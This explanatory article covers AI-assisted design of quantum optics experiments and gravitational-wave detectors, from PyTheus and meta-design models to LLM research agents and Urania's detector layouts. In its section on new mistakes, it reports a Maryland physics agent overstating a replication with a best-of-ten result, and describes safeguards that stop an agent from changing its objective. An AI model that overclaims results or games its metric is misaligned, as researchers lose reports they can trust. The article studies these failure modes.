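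Rishi Rajasekaran proved the conjecture in September 2026 with the AI systems Codex and Claude, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, verified the proof. Chandran and Gajjala's October paper still treats the conjecture as open. So does one background sentence in the November paper by Krenn and colleagues, although that paper's conclusion and table of results report the full proof.

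That November paper explains an earlier and weaker result, which Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus found in April 2026. The result is that N photons can never form a GHZ state of N or more dimensions when N is even and at least four. The argument is short, and for four photons and four modes it runs as follows.

Given a proposed graph, we can measure photon 1 in an equal mixture of all four modes, so that the result doesn't reveal which mode it was in. Photon 1 came from a crystal together with photon 2, 3 or 4. The amplitudes for each possible partner to be in each mode form a table with three rows and four columns.

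If one column contains only zeros, the partner can never be in that mode, so photons 2, 3 and 4 can't all be found in it. In a real GHZ state, photon 1 would give the chosen result and the other three would all be found in that mode once in 16 tries.

If no column is all zeros, at least one of the four modes is not the only nonzero entry in any row, because three rows can exclude at most three modes. For that mode, one can choose measurements on photons 2, 3 and 4 that cancel the contribution of every possible partner. The pair-generated state then never gives this combination of results, but a GHZ state sometimes does. Either way, the proposed graph has not produced the GHZ state.

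The counting argument fails for three modes because three rows can exclude all of them. It must fail there, since the worked example above is a design for four photons and three modes.

Nobody has yet explained Rajasekaran's full proof in the same way, although Krenn and colleagues say that it builds on a related idea. When a search finds nothing, researchers normally can't tell whether the design doesn't exist or the program missed it. Because of the proof, physicists now know that no design using only pair sources and ordinary optics can produce a three-dimensional GHZ state of six photons, so they need to change the component list.

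One option is to add photons that signal success. Another is to use sources that emit three photons at a time. Li and Liu (2026), in *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources*, proved with GPT that such sources can reach any dimension if there are enough paths. Six paths are enough for ten dimensions, because the 20 possible triples of paths form ten complementary pairs and each pair can have its own colour. Physicists have made photon triplets, but getting 20 triplet sources to work together coherently would be very difficult.

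### Theseus and PyTheus

Graphs also changed how the programs search. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* describes how MELVIN's successor, Theseus, adjusts the weights of a graph by gradient descent. The full graph serves as the oversized layout, because an edge of weight zero represents an absent crystal. For four photons with three modes, the full graph has 54 edges (nine colour combinations for each of six pairs of paths), and the GHZ solution needs only six.

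A suitable loss for such a search is

L(w) = 1 − |⟨target|ψ(w)⟩|²

where ψ(w) is the normalised state that the graph produces with weights w. The loss is zero when the graph produces exactly the target. Once Theseus has a solution, it deletes edges until removing any more would spoil the state.

*Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020) introduces Theseus and contrasts it with earlier work in which a random process took tens of thousands of processor-hours to find a useful design. Scientific American calls Theseus "orders of magnitude faster" than MELVIN. The deletions also save people time. Krenn's group needed days or weeks to make sense of a MELVIN design but could read most Theseus designs almost at once, although reading a graph may not amount to understanding the experiment.

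The graph method has its own limits. The number of perfect matchings grows quickly, from three for four paths to 15 for six and 945 for ten. With ten photons and three modes, a full calculation of the state adds up about 56 million products, and a gradient search repeats that calculation many times. Researchers also have to turn the graph into a real arrangement of crystals and lasers, and some graphs are much easier to build than others.

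PyTheus is an open-source program that applies the approach to a wider range of problems. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) reports using it to find entangled states, measurement schemes, communication protocols and quantum gates, the basic operations of a quantum computer. Physicists had built several computer-designed experiments by then, but most of the field had not taken up the approach, and the team wanted more laboratories to use such programs. PyTheus solves one problem at a time, whereas meta-design looks for a rule that covers a whole family of problems.

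### Path identity in the laboratory

The first tests of path identity as a source of entanglement used pairs of photons. Kysela, Erhard and colleagues demonstrated the method in Vienna with photons that had more than two levels each (*Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity*, 2019).

A team led by Lan-Tian Feng at the University of Science and Technology of China, working with Krenn, then tried the four-photon version of the interference effect. Four crystals feed four detectors, and the physicists can increase or suppress fourfold coincidences by changing a phase. The team put the set-up on a single chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. On a table, it would have taken up about a square metre, and Steinberg told Scientific American that a single part drifting by a thousandth of a hair's width could have washed out the effect.

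The Nanjing experiment is a more direct test of a program's design. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, used PyTheus to find a way to entangle two photons that have never interacted and don't come from the same source. The standard method, entanglement swapping, starts with two entangled pairs. A Bell-state measurement, made jointly on one photon from each pair, leaves the other two entangled. The new design needs neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement.

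Its graph has four vertices and four edges, 1–3, 2–4, 1–2 and 3–4, so there are two perfect matchings. If the sources on 1–3 and 2–4 fire, photons 1 and 4 are both vertically polarised. If the sources on 1–2 and 3–4 fire, they are both horizontal. Photons 2 and 3 are vertical in both cases and reveal nothing about which sources fired. The result is

(|HH⟩ + |VV⟩) for photons 1 and 4, and |VV⟩ for photons 2 and 3

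There is no edge between 1 and 4, which is why the design is surprising. No source ever emits those two photons together.

Wang and colleagues sent laser pulses through a crystal and reflected them back through it, so that one crystal served as all four sources. They measured a fidelity of 86.8% with the ideal entangled state. They also ran a Bell test, which combines the correlations at several measurement settings into a number S. Local realism limits S to 2, and the team measured 2.27 ± 0.08, more than three standard deviations above the limit.

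In a second version, the team detected only photon 2 as the signal and ignored photon 3. This meant also counting unwanted events in which two photons arrive in path 2, so the team turned down two of the sources to make these rarer. The fidelity fell to 61.4%, well above the 50% needed to prove entanglement. This supports the team's suggestion that quantum networks could use fewer extra photons, although a link with 61.4% fidelity would be poor. The experiment confirmed that PyTheus's scheme works, but only for events that the physicists select afterwards. Most events don't count, because the sources usually don't put one photon in each path.

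A later experiment at Nanjing led to a dispute about what such results mean. *Violation of Bell Inequality with Unentangled Photons* (2025) reports that four-photon interference exceeded the limit of local realism in a Bell test by more than four standard deviations. The team attributes this to path identity and argues that the set-up contained no entanglement. *Simple explanation of apparent Bell nonlocality of unentangled photons* (2025) accepts the measurements but calls the conclusion a misinterpretation. A basic theorem supports this objection, because it shows that unentangled particles can't violate a Bell inequality in a properly arranged test. It is therefore more likely that the experiment did not meet all the conditions of a standard Bell test, or that it involved entanglement the team did not count.

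## Language models that write design rules and propose experiments

Physicists use PyTheus to look for states one at a time, but many of these states belong to families. For example, the two-level GHZ states of four, six, eight and more photons follow one pattern, so a single rule might cover them all. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write such a rule as a computer program, a task called meta-design. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2026.

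### Training on random programs

To learn this, a model needs many examples of state families, each paired with a program that designs the experiments. Few such examples existed, and physicists had rules for only four of the 20 families the team wanted to solve.

The team got around this by starting with the programs. Calculating which states a program produces is routine, but finding a program that produces given states is hard, much as differentiating a formula is easier than integrating one. They wrote software that generates random programs, ran each program for N = 0, 1 and 2, and simulated the resulting experiments, which have four, six and eight photons. Each training pair consists of three states and the program that produced them.

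Most random programs are useless because they include crystals that can never contribute to an event in which every detector fires. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Sequence-to-Sequence Transformers*, the documentation for Arlt, Duan and colleagues' code, reports that one processor needed about half an hour to find a usable arrangement. The team collected about 200,000 of these and reused each one many times with different photon modes and weights to produce 56 million training pairs.

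The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and was trained only on these pairs. It has 133 million adjustable numbers, which makes it tiny by current standards. It takes three states as text. For the GHZ family, the first is `+1[xxxx] +1[yyyy]`, where x and y stand for the two modes. The model then writes a short Python program that contains the variable N. Because it chooses each symbol partly at random, the same input can lead to different programs. For each family, the team ran the model for four hours on one graphics card and got between 800 and 2,500 programs.

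### A program that works three times and then fails

The model wrote this program for the GHZ family. It is shown here without the terms that are multiplied by zero and without the weights, which are all 1:

```
e(2*N+3, 1,     1, 1)
e(2*N+2, 0,     1, 1)
e(0,     2*N+3, 0, 0)
e(2*N+2, 2*N+1, 0, 0)
for i in range(N):
    e(3*i+2, i+3,   1, 1)
    e(2*i+1, 2*i+2, 0, 0)
```

The command `e(p, q, m, n)` places a crystal that sends one photon into path p in mode m and the other into path q in mode n. The program generates these designs:

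```
N = 0   mode 0:  0–3  1–2
        mode 1:  0–2  1–3

N = 1   mode 0:  0–5  1–2  3–4
        mode 1:  0–4  1–5  2–3

N = 2   mode 0:  0–7  1–2  3–4  5–6
        mode 1:  0–6  1–7  2–3  4–5

N = 3   mode 0:  0–9  1–2  3–4  5–6  7–8
        mode 1:  0–8  1–9  2–3  4–5  5–8
```

In the first three designs, the crystals form a single ring in which the two modes alternate. A ring with an even number of paths has only two perfect matchings, one for each mode, so the photons are all in mode 0 or all in mode 1, as a GHZ state requires. At N = 3, the last mode-1 crystal joins paths 5 and 8, which already have mode-1 crystals, instead of paths 6 and 7, which have none. The term with ten photons in mode 1 therefore disappears, and the fidelity drops from 1 to 0.5.

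The team catches such errors by also running every program for N = 3 and N = 4, which correspond to ten and twelve photons. The training data includes no states of these sizes. This program failed the test, but the model also wrote a correct one for the GHZ family.

A reader can also repair the faulty program by changing the first line in the loop to `e(2*i+2, 2*i+3, 1, 1)`, which closes the ring for every N. Reasoning from the code covers all sizes, including those no one has tested. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) presents readable code as the main advantage of the method. Readable code also helped with a second model, which designs circuits for quantum computers. That model wrote a correct five-line rule for GHZ states, and anyone who knows the commands can see that its last two commands cancel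 out.

### Six families out of 20

For each family, the team kept the program that stayed correct for longest:

| Sizes for which the best program was correct | Number of families |
|---|---|
| All sizes tested, from 4 to 12 photons | 6 |
| 4, 6 and 8 photons only | 6 |
| 4 and 6 photons only | 4 |
| 4 photons only | 4 |

The model solved all four families with known rules and found new rules for two of the 16 that had none.

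One new rule produces states that physicists know from experiments with Rydberg atoms, where an excited atom prevents its neighbours from being excited. In the photon version, two neighbouring photons are never both in mode 1. The four-photon state has five terms, and the next two states have eight and 13. The other new rule produces states from the Majumdar–Ghosh model, a theory of magnetism in a chain of particles. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design*, a Physics World article, that the team checked the designs by simulation and that nobody had yet built them. The model also found a different construction for a family of states that physicists had already solved.

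The six families in the second row of the table show that three examples don't determine a rule, just as 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 or with 7. For a family called Dyck 1, the program matched all three examples, but its larger states lacked some of the required terms. Its designs also contained crystals that did nothing. The team suggests training on more than three examples, which would reduce the ambiguity but not remove it.

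The last eight failures are harder to explain. The rules may be too complicated for the model, or there may be no design with these components, as with the three-level GHZ state of six photons. Where a rule does exist, it saves a great deal of computing. PyTheus has to run a new search for ten photons and another for twelve, but a correct program generates either design almost immediately.

### AI-Mandel: choosing the question as well

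People chose all 20 families. Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, wanted a system that could also choose what to look for. Their program, AI-Mandel, consists of several agents, which are language models with a task and access to tools. All of them run on OpenAI's o4-mini. They work in this order:

1. A "researcher" receives three random abstracts of quantum physics papers, information about PyTheus, and two concepts to combine. The concepts come from Impact4Cast, a program that predicts which unexplored combinations could have high impact. The researcher can search the literature before it drafts three ideas and picks one.
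2. A "novelty supervisor" compares the idea with earlier AI-Mandel ideas and published PyTheus designs. It accepts the idea or sends it back with criticism.
3. A "judge" checks whether the physics makes sense and whether PyTheus could handle the problem.
4. An "expert" turns an accepted idea into a configuration file for PyTheus. If PyTheus returns an error, the expert tries again.
5. PyTheus searches for a design, and physicists look at the result.

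The first three agents accepted 187 ideas. The expert made 804 attempts to implement them, of which 739 succeeded, and 184 of the ideas succeeded at least once. Success means that PyTheus ran successfully on the expert's file, which doesn't show that the file described the idea correctly.

One idea in the published files was a SUM gate for two photons with three levels each. The gate should leave the first photon's level i unchanged and change the second photon's level from j to i + j, starting again at 0 after 2. The file lists the required output for all nine inputs, but three are wrong. Whenever the sum passes 2, both photons are given the new value, so input (1, 2) gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0). Inputs (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) all have the same output, which cannot happen in a SUM gate.

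Two other files specify much less than the written ideas describe. The agent described a "quantum perceptron", a neural-network building block with adjustable weights, but the file specifies a fixed AND gate. Another idea was to reproduce a topological phase transition, but its file specifies only an ordinary entangled pair. All three ideas are among the seven that the physicists selected as the most interesting, though they say the precise design for the topological idea is still an open question.

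The system's own developers made the selection, and they didn't compare AI-Mandel's ideas with people's ideas in a blind test. The best evidence of quality is that they developed two of the seven into separate papers. One extends the Nanjing method of entangling photons that never interacted to the encoded qubits used in error correction. The other began with a gate that swaps the states of two distant photons. While analysing AI-Mandel's solution, the physicists noticed that it contained a new form of quantum teleportation, which AI-Mandel had not recognised as new.

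### Anubuddhi: from a sentence to an optical table

Physicists who want to use PyTheus have to learn its graphs and configuration files. *Anubuddhi* (Rithvik, 2025) describes a system that instead accepts requests in ordinary language, like "Design a Hong-Ou-Mandel interferometer". A language model assembles the layout from more than 50 basic components, such as lasers, crystals and detectors, and can define special equipment when needed. It also receives up to five similar designs that users approved earlier. This growing collection works rather like MELVIN's toolbox, except that a person decides what goes into it.

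Anubuddhi then simulates the design, either with a fixed set of quantum optics tools or with code that the language model writes from scratch. In the second case, a language model reviews the code before it runs and afterwards scores how well it represents the design, from 0 to 10. If the score is below 6 or the code crashes, the system revises the code, up to three times.

Rithvik ran 13 experiments in both modes and reported the better result for each. The scores were 8 or 9, and simulations written from scratch did better in 11 cases. By this measure, the simulations supported every design. But the experiments were all well known, so the test shows that Anubuddhi can reproduce established designs but doesn't show whether it can find new ones. A language model also gave the scores, which measure whether the code simulates the right experiment. Rithvik warns that an expert still has to check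 the numbers.

The Hong-Ou-Mandel experiment, for example, scored 9. It isolates the beam-splitter interference that the Vienna GHZ experiment also used, so the two detectors should rarely click at the same time. In the simulation, joint clicks fell from 20,761 to 2,983. Anubuddhi reported a visibility (the relative depth of this dip) of 0.75, although the settings should have given about 0.93. Rithvik attributes the difference mainly to random counting noise.

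Noise is far too small to explain the difference. A visibility of 0.93 would leave about 1,450 joint clicks, and random variation in a count of 2,983 is only about 55. Part of the difference comes from how visibility is defined. The usual formula for this experiment, (maximum − minimum) / maximum, gives 0.86, while the reported 0.75 matches (maximum − minimum) / (maximum + minimum). The layout and the general shape of the result are right, but the reported visibility would mislead a physicist who relied on it.

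### The Maryland study

Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, a study mainly from the University of Maryland, give agents a narrower role. A physicist directs the work and is responsible for the result. Their paper, dated 12 October 2026, sets out ten requirements:

1. Report findings honestly, including failures, and never manipulate a metric.
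2. Check results with tests and independent agents.
3. Break problems into steps that someone can check, and record where each input came from.
4. Give agents explicit instructions, with reasons and context.
5. Keep the material an agent is working with short and relevant.
6. Involve people where they are most needed, especially before risky actions.
7. Improve the framework in response to experience.
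8. Use equipment and computing time efficiently.
9. Base each step on the relevant physics, including units, geometry and uncertainty.
10. Use dedicated procedures for controlling real equipment.

The team put these into practice in PhysKit, a set of 26 written procedures for agents. For a long design task, the physicist and the agent agree on an objective function, which the framework then locks so that the agent can't change it to get a better score. The agent proposes designs, tests them and plans what to try next, often for hours without supervision.

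One of the six case studies concerns a device that produces circularly polarised microwaves. Certain defects in hexagonal boron nitride, a crystal that can be made very thin, act as tiny magnetic sensors and need these microwaves near zero magnetic field. Another group had published a cross-shaped design for such a device, but without enough detail for the Maryland team to copy it.

The objective function was the strength of the circularly polarised field at the crystal for a given amplifier power. The agent could choose the shape, the materials and all the copper dimensions, so this was a structure search. The constraints came from the laboratory. For example, copper tracks had to be at least 100 micrometres wide because the in-house milling machine couldn't make narrower ones, and no metal could block the view of the crystal.

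Over six days, the agent ran 418 simulations of 313 different designs. It settled on a symmetric copper cross, the same basic shape as the published device. According to the simulation, the device can flip the defects' spins in 4.2 nanoseconds, faster than in many earlier experiments. The field is 2.7 times as strong as in the best design from the agent's first round, a figure that measures progress during the search and not an advantage over a human design.

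The agent also unexpectedly found that a hole about a millimetre wide in the metal layer beneath the crystal strengthened the field by between 3% and 15%. The effect appeared in all 13 pairs of otherwise identical boards with tracks of the final width. The device reflects 81% of the incoming microwave power, and none of the 4,896 circuits the agent tried reduced this enough, so the final design includes a part that protects the amplifier. The physicists twice had to correct the agent's physics. They are still having the device made and tested.

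In a second case study, the task was to design a sequence of microwave pulses rather than a device. Such sequences protect spins from disturbances. The baseline was a sequence that an earlier team had found with reinforcement learning. After three hours the agent was stuck. A physicist told it to consult the literature, and it then made its largest single improvement. Later, a separate reasoning model spent an hour on the problem and produced a sequence with 753 times less error than the baseline.

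That sequence scored best on the objective function but was not the best one to use. The agent warned that it did poorly in additional tests, and when the physicists simulated small random differences between the spins, it soon did worse than the baseline. Another sequence, with almost 30 times less error than the baseline by the main score, beat the baseline in every test. These results are also simulated, and the team is planning an experiment.

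### New abilities and new mistakes

MELVIN and PyTheus search for exactly what a physicist has specified. They cannot read a paper, suggest a target or detect that a search needs a different approach. Language models can now do all three to some extent. The Maryland agent could switch between trying every option, random search and methods from the literature, whereas people using the older programs choose the approach in advance.

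The drawback is that mistakes can enter earlier. If the file specifies the wrong gate, PyTheus may correctly calculate a design for that gate. Whether anyone notices the error depends on the check. An exact calculation of the fidelity immediately exposed the faulty GHZ program. A language model that judges whether code matches a description is a weaker safeguard, as Anubuddhi's 9 out of 10 shows.

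Independent checks help. In another Maryland case study, an agent spent 20.8 hours setting up and improving a real magnetic resonance spectrometer, then claimed to have replicated its record precision. A separate audit rejected the claim because the record was the best of ten runs with identical settings. Reed and colleagues haven't yet measured how much better the same models perform with PhysKit than without it.

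Current language models would probably make fewer mistakes like the one in the SUM gate file. AI-Mandel's o4-mini dates from 2025, and the models that Anubuddhi supports include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are older still. Current models have also done well on related problems where a computer can check every step, including the 2026 proof about GHZ states. Reed and colleagues point out that experimental physics has no equivalent of a proof checker, since models of real equipment are approximate and someone has to measure whether they are good enough.

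## Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational-wave detector has arms kilometres long, so the evidence for a new layout comes almost entirely from calculation. By one estimate, a design from Krenn's group could search nearly 70 times as much of the universe for a certain kind of signal as the competing human design.

### How LIGO measures a passing wave

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. According to *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025), there are four large ground-based detectors: two LIGO detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan. *Interferometer Techniques for Gravitational-Wave Detection* (Bond, Brown and colleagues, 2009) describes such detectors as Michelson interferometers with additional optical parts.

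In LIGO, a laser shines on a beam splitter, which sends half the light down each of two perpendicular arms, both four kilometres long. Mirrors send the light back, and the two beams meet again at the beam splitter. The operators set the arm lengths so that the returning beams almost cancel on the side where the photodetector sits. A gravitational wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other, and half a cycle later it does the reverse. This changes how completely the beams cancel, and therefore how much light reaches the photodetector.

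The strength of a gravitational wave is its strain:

h = ΔL / L

L is the length of an arm, and ΔL is the difference in length that the wave causes between the two arms. For a strain of 10⁻²¹ and four-kilometre arms, ΔL is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

A plain Michelson interferometer could not measure this, so LIGO has several additions:

- A second mirror in each arm forms a cavity. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group, puts the number of bounces at about 300, which makes a four-kilometre arm act like one of about 1,200 kilometres.
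- A power-recycling mirror catches light that is heading back to the laser and returns it to the interferometer.
- A signal-recycling mirror at the output changes how strongly the detector responds to different frequencies.
- A source of squeezed light reduces the quantum noise.

At the output, the light meets a reference beam. Physicists can shift this beam to choose whether they read the light's amplitude (the height of the wave), its phase (the timing of the peaks) or a mixture of the two.

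### What limits the measurement

Strain sensitivity describes how weak a wave the detector can pick out at each frequency f:

n(f) = noise in the readout / response of the readout to strain

A detector's strain sensitivity, n, is the strain that would produce a signal as large as the noise, so a lower value is better. Its unit is one over the square root of a hertz, because random noise grows with the square root of the frequency range. If n is 10⁻²³ across a range of 100 hertz, the noise in that range equals a strain of 10⁻²². A sensitivity gain of two means that n has halved.

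Part of the noise comes from the light. A steady laser beam delivers its photons at random times. If a million photons arrive on average, the count typically varies by about 1,000, or 0.1%. With four million, it varies by about 2,000, or 0.05%. This variation is called shot noise, and more laser power reduces it as a fraction of the total light.

But photons also push on the mirrors, and a random stream of photons pushes unevenly. This radiation pressure noise grows with the laser power P. A heavy mirror barely responds to rapid pushes, so the effect matters mainly at low frequencies. Leaving out some effects of the cavities, the quantum noise is

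n² = a/P + bP/f⁴

where a and b depend on the arms and mirrors. The best power is P = f²√(a/b), which gives n² = 2√(ab)/f². Physicists call this minimum the standard quantum limit. With 40-kilogram mirrors and four-kilometre arms, it is about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ per root hertz at 100 hertz. No single power is right everywhere, since the best power at 200 hertz is four times the best power at 100.

The limit applies only if shot noise and radiation pressure noise are uncorrelated. A layout that correlates them can make them partly cancel, so a search can look for layouts that do this.

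Squeezed light helps by reducing noise in one property of the light while increasing it in another. Since 2023, LIGO has used a 300-metre filter cavity to vary the squeezing with frequency, reducing phase noise at high frequencies and amplitude noise at low ones.

The other main noise sources are heat and ground motion, which don't involve photons. Heat makes the molecules in the mirror coatings jiggle, which moves the reflecting surface. Thermal and seismic noise are strongest at low frequencies, and a new arrangement of mirrors reduces them much less than it reduces quantum noise.

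### A grid that can become many interferometers

Krenn and colleagues searched with Urania, the program that uses gradients to adjust one oversized layout. They posted a preprint in 2023, and *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025. The layout is a grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator, a device that sends light along different routes depending on its direction of travel. Lasers or sources of squeezed light line three sides of the grid, and the detector is on the fourth. A four-by-four grid has up to 310 settings, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463.

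The limits on the settings follow the plans for LIGO Voyager, a future version of LIGO with cold silicon mirrors. No path may be longer than four kilometres. Mirrors may weigh between 10 grams and 200 kilograms, and squeezing may reduce the noise power by at most 10 decibels, to a tenth of its original level. At most 3.5 megawatts of light may bounce off an optical element, and at most two kilowatts may pass through it.

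For each candidate, the simulator Finesse stretches the horizontal paths while shrinking the vertical ones, as a gravitational wave would, and calculates the change at the detector. It then follows quantum fluctuations from every open port to the readout and adds the laser's own noise, using values measured at LIGO. The objective function, written as a loss, is

loss = ∫ log n(f) df + penalties for too much light power

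The integral runs over the frequencies that matter for one astronomical target. Because of the logarithm, halving the noise counts equally whether the noise started high or low. The program evaluates the integral at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, it found designs that worked well only at the frequencies tested.

Developing and running the programs took about two years, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. Most of the lasers and squeezers in the raw designs were unnecessary, and automatic pruning removed them. The physicists simplified three designs further by hand, partly by substituting lasers of the same strength and phase for paths that carried almost no signal.

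The team published the best designs as the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. The paper usually gives the total as 50, but its counts for the individual targets add up to 59, and its chart of the collection also shows 59.

### Gains over LIGO Voyager

The baseline is Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO, after the team had tuned more than 50 of its settings for each target. It is a demanding baseline because Voyager is already expected to be much better than today's detectors. There are other plans for improving LIGO, such as the upgrade studied in *LIGO A♯* (2026).

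| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs found | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband, mainly black hole mergers | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 | 9.0 |

These gains are at the most favourable frequency, and the average across a band can be much lower. The best supernova design is up to 4.0 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager but only 1.6 times as sensitive on average. The best post-merger design has a higher average of 4.1 times. The broadband design improves sensitivity mostly at low frequencies, which could let astronomers spot a pair of neutron stars earlier and alert telescope operators before the stars collide.

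The figures in the table include quantum and laser noise but not thermal or seismic noise. Leaving out seismic noise has a negligible effect in the supernova and post-merger bands, but it matters a great deal between 10 and 30 hertz. The Zoo contains designs that beat Voyager with thermal and seismic noise included, but the gains in the table are not from that comparison.

### From sensitivity to volume

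The strain from a source is inversely proportional to its distance. If n falls by a factor of g across the relevant frequencies, the detector can pick up the same source g times as far away. The volume it can search grows by a factor of g³, as long as the distances are small enough to ignore the expansion of the universe.

For the post-merger design,

4.1³ ≈ 69

Krenn and colleagues give a factor of 68.7 in volume, presumably from an unrounded average. If Voyager detected one signal from the vibrating remnant of two merged neutron stars every ten years, this design would detect about seven a year. These signals could reveal how matter behaves at extreme density. For supernovae, the average gain of 1.6 becomes a factor of 3.8 in volume. LIGO has never detected a supernova, so even 3.8 times the expected rate may be very low.

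The 5.3 in the table is the gain at one frequency, but a real signal covers many, so cubing it would overstate the gain in observable volume. Caltech Experimental Gravity gives a volume gain of about 50 for the post-merger target, which corresponds to an average sensitivity gain of 3.7. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light writes that the designs could improve "the range of detectable signals by more than an order of magnitude". That increase applies to the volume, not the distance, and only for some targets.

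The large post-merger volume gain, 68.7, also applies to the full design. The hand-simplified version has half the sensitivity, so if the loss is even across the band, its volume gain is 68.7 / 2³, or about 8.6, which is still a large improvement.

### Why Quanta reported 10 to 15 percent

Adhikari gave Quanta Magazine a much smaller estimate. He said LIGO would have been "something like 10 or 15% better" from the start if the physicists had known the program's idea when they built it.

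The two figures measure different things. Adhikari was describing how much one idea could have improved LIGO as built, with all its real noise. The paper's gains come from complete new layouts, compared with a future detector in chosen frequency ranges and without thermal or seismic noise.

The last difference alone can shrink a gain enormously. Independent noises add as squares. Suppose quantum noise makes up a fifth of the noise power at some frequency, and a new layout reduces quantum noise by a factor of 4.2. The remaining noise power is

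0.8 + 0.2/4.2² ≈ 0.81

and the sensitivity improves by 1/√0.81, or about 11%. Adhikari may have reached his estimate quite differently, but the example shows that a fourfold gain in quantum noise and a 10% gain in total sensitivity can both be true. Cubing works for the smaller figure too. A detector that is 10% to 15% more sensitive searches 33% to 52% more volume.

### The ring and the Russian theory

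Adhikari's estimate is based on adding a three-kilometre ring between the interferometer and the detector, where light circulates before the detector measures it. Quanta Magazine reports that physicists needed months to understand the design and then recognised a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier. The ring is very probably the three-kilometre filter cavity in the broadband design of Krenn and colleagues, who compare its effect to the variational readout scheme.

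The scheme relies on the fact that the light carries a record of how it pushed the mirrors. In simplified form, the light leaving the interferometer has

```
amplitude = A
phase     = φ − K·A + signal
```

A and φ are random quantum fluctuations. The term K·A is radiation pressure noise: a fluctuation in amplitude pushed the mirrors, and the movement of the mirrors shifted the phase. If physicists measure only the phase, they get the signal with both kinds of noise. If they measure the phase plus K times the amplitude, they get

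φ − K·A + signal + K·A = φ + signal

The mirrors still shake, but the measurement subtracts the effect.

K depends on frequency. At low frequencies it is roughly proportional to 1/f², so it is four times as large at 50 hertz as at 100. This is a problem because an ordinary readout measures the same mixture of phase and amplitude at every frequency. A filter cavity changes the light by a different amount at each frequency, so a fixed readout measures the right mixture at all of them.

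To do this at around 50 hertz, the cavity has to store light for about three milliseconds. In that time the light travels 900 kilometres, or 150 round trips of a three-kilometre cavity. If each of the two mirrors loses five millionths of the light per bounce, the total loss is about 0.15%. In a 30-metre cavity with the same mirrors, the light would make 15,000 round trips and lose about 14%. Making the cavity long therefore keeps losses low, but it is also expensive.

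Sergey Vyatchanin and colleagues in Moscow, the Russian physicists Quanta mentions without naming, developed variational measurement in the 1990s. In 2001, Vyatchanin, Kip Thorne and three others worked out how to use it in a LIGO-type detector, in a paper that Krenn and colleagues cite. Theorists kept working on the idea. *Path-Degenerate Quantum Interferometry for Loss Resilience in Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) cites a 2007 paper by Farid Khalili on using it in next-generation detectors.

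Thorne, one of LIGO's founders, had already published on the principle behind the ring, though according to Quanta nobody had pursued it experimentally. The physicist Aephraim Steinberg therefore seems to overstate the case when he says in Quanta's article that anything new from the program is something thousands of people had failed to think of. The search revived a neglected idea and combined it with other parts in a new way. For example, the design sends a little light from the filter cavity back into the interferometer, which improves the sensitivity at 30 hertz by a further factor of 1.4.

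Caltech Experimental Gravity instead attributes the broadband gain to a new form of signal recycling that widens the range of frequencies. The paper's explanation, variational readout, has better support. Its calculations show that amplitude fluctuations entering the interferometer hardly reach the readout, which is the effect variational readout should have.

### Strange arms and very light mirrors

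The laser arrangement is the most unusual-looking part of the broadband design, but it does not make the detector more sensitive. Two lasers feed the arms separately, instead of one laser shining on a central beam splitter, and the beam splitter sits at the corner of the L. The laser light from the two arms cancels at the output while the signals add. Each laser needs only 36 watts, compared with 152 watts for Voyager's single laser. When the team replaced this arrangement with Voyager's, the detector's response stayed the same.

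Most of the solutions that the team examined use this arrangement. It resembles a detector that Ronald Drever, another of LIGO's founders, proposed in 1983, and a design that Teng Zhang and colleagues published in 2023.

The supernova design also feeds the signal into a cavity whose mirrors weigh only 10 grams. Light easily moves such mirrors, and the design uses this to amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little quantum noise. Physicists already knew that light pressure could act like a spring in LIGO, and Krenn and colleagues describe the new version as a generalisation of that effect. The post-merger design also uses 10-gram mirrors and has a 100-metre filter cavity.

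### Practical objections

Thermal noise is the most serious objection to the published gains. The first simplified designs had far too much of it, especially in the short cavities, so Krenn and colleagues raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to five metres and optimised the designs again. A longer cavity allows a wider beam, which averages out more of the random motion in the coating. This helped, but they write that the broadband design still needs better coatings to get the full benefit at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity is more optimistic and puts thermal noise below quantum noise in all three simplified designs. The lightweight mirrors are another problem because they absorb some of the strong light and are hard to cool. The team suggests optical refrigeration, a new technique.

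A wider beam also brings a cavity closer to the point where it can no longer hold the light. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a much simpler search, which adjusted only the arm length and mirror curvature of a LIGO-like detector. Most of the improvement came from working closer to the edge of stability. The paper suggests agreeing on a safety margin with the detector's operators early in the design, which seems sensible for Urania's designs too.

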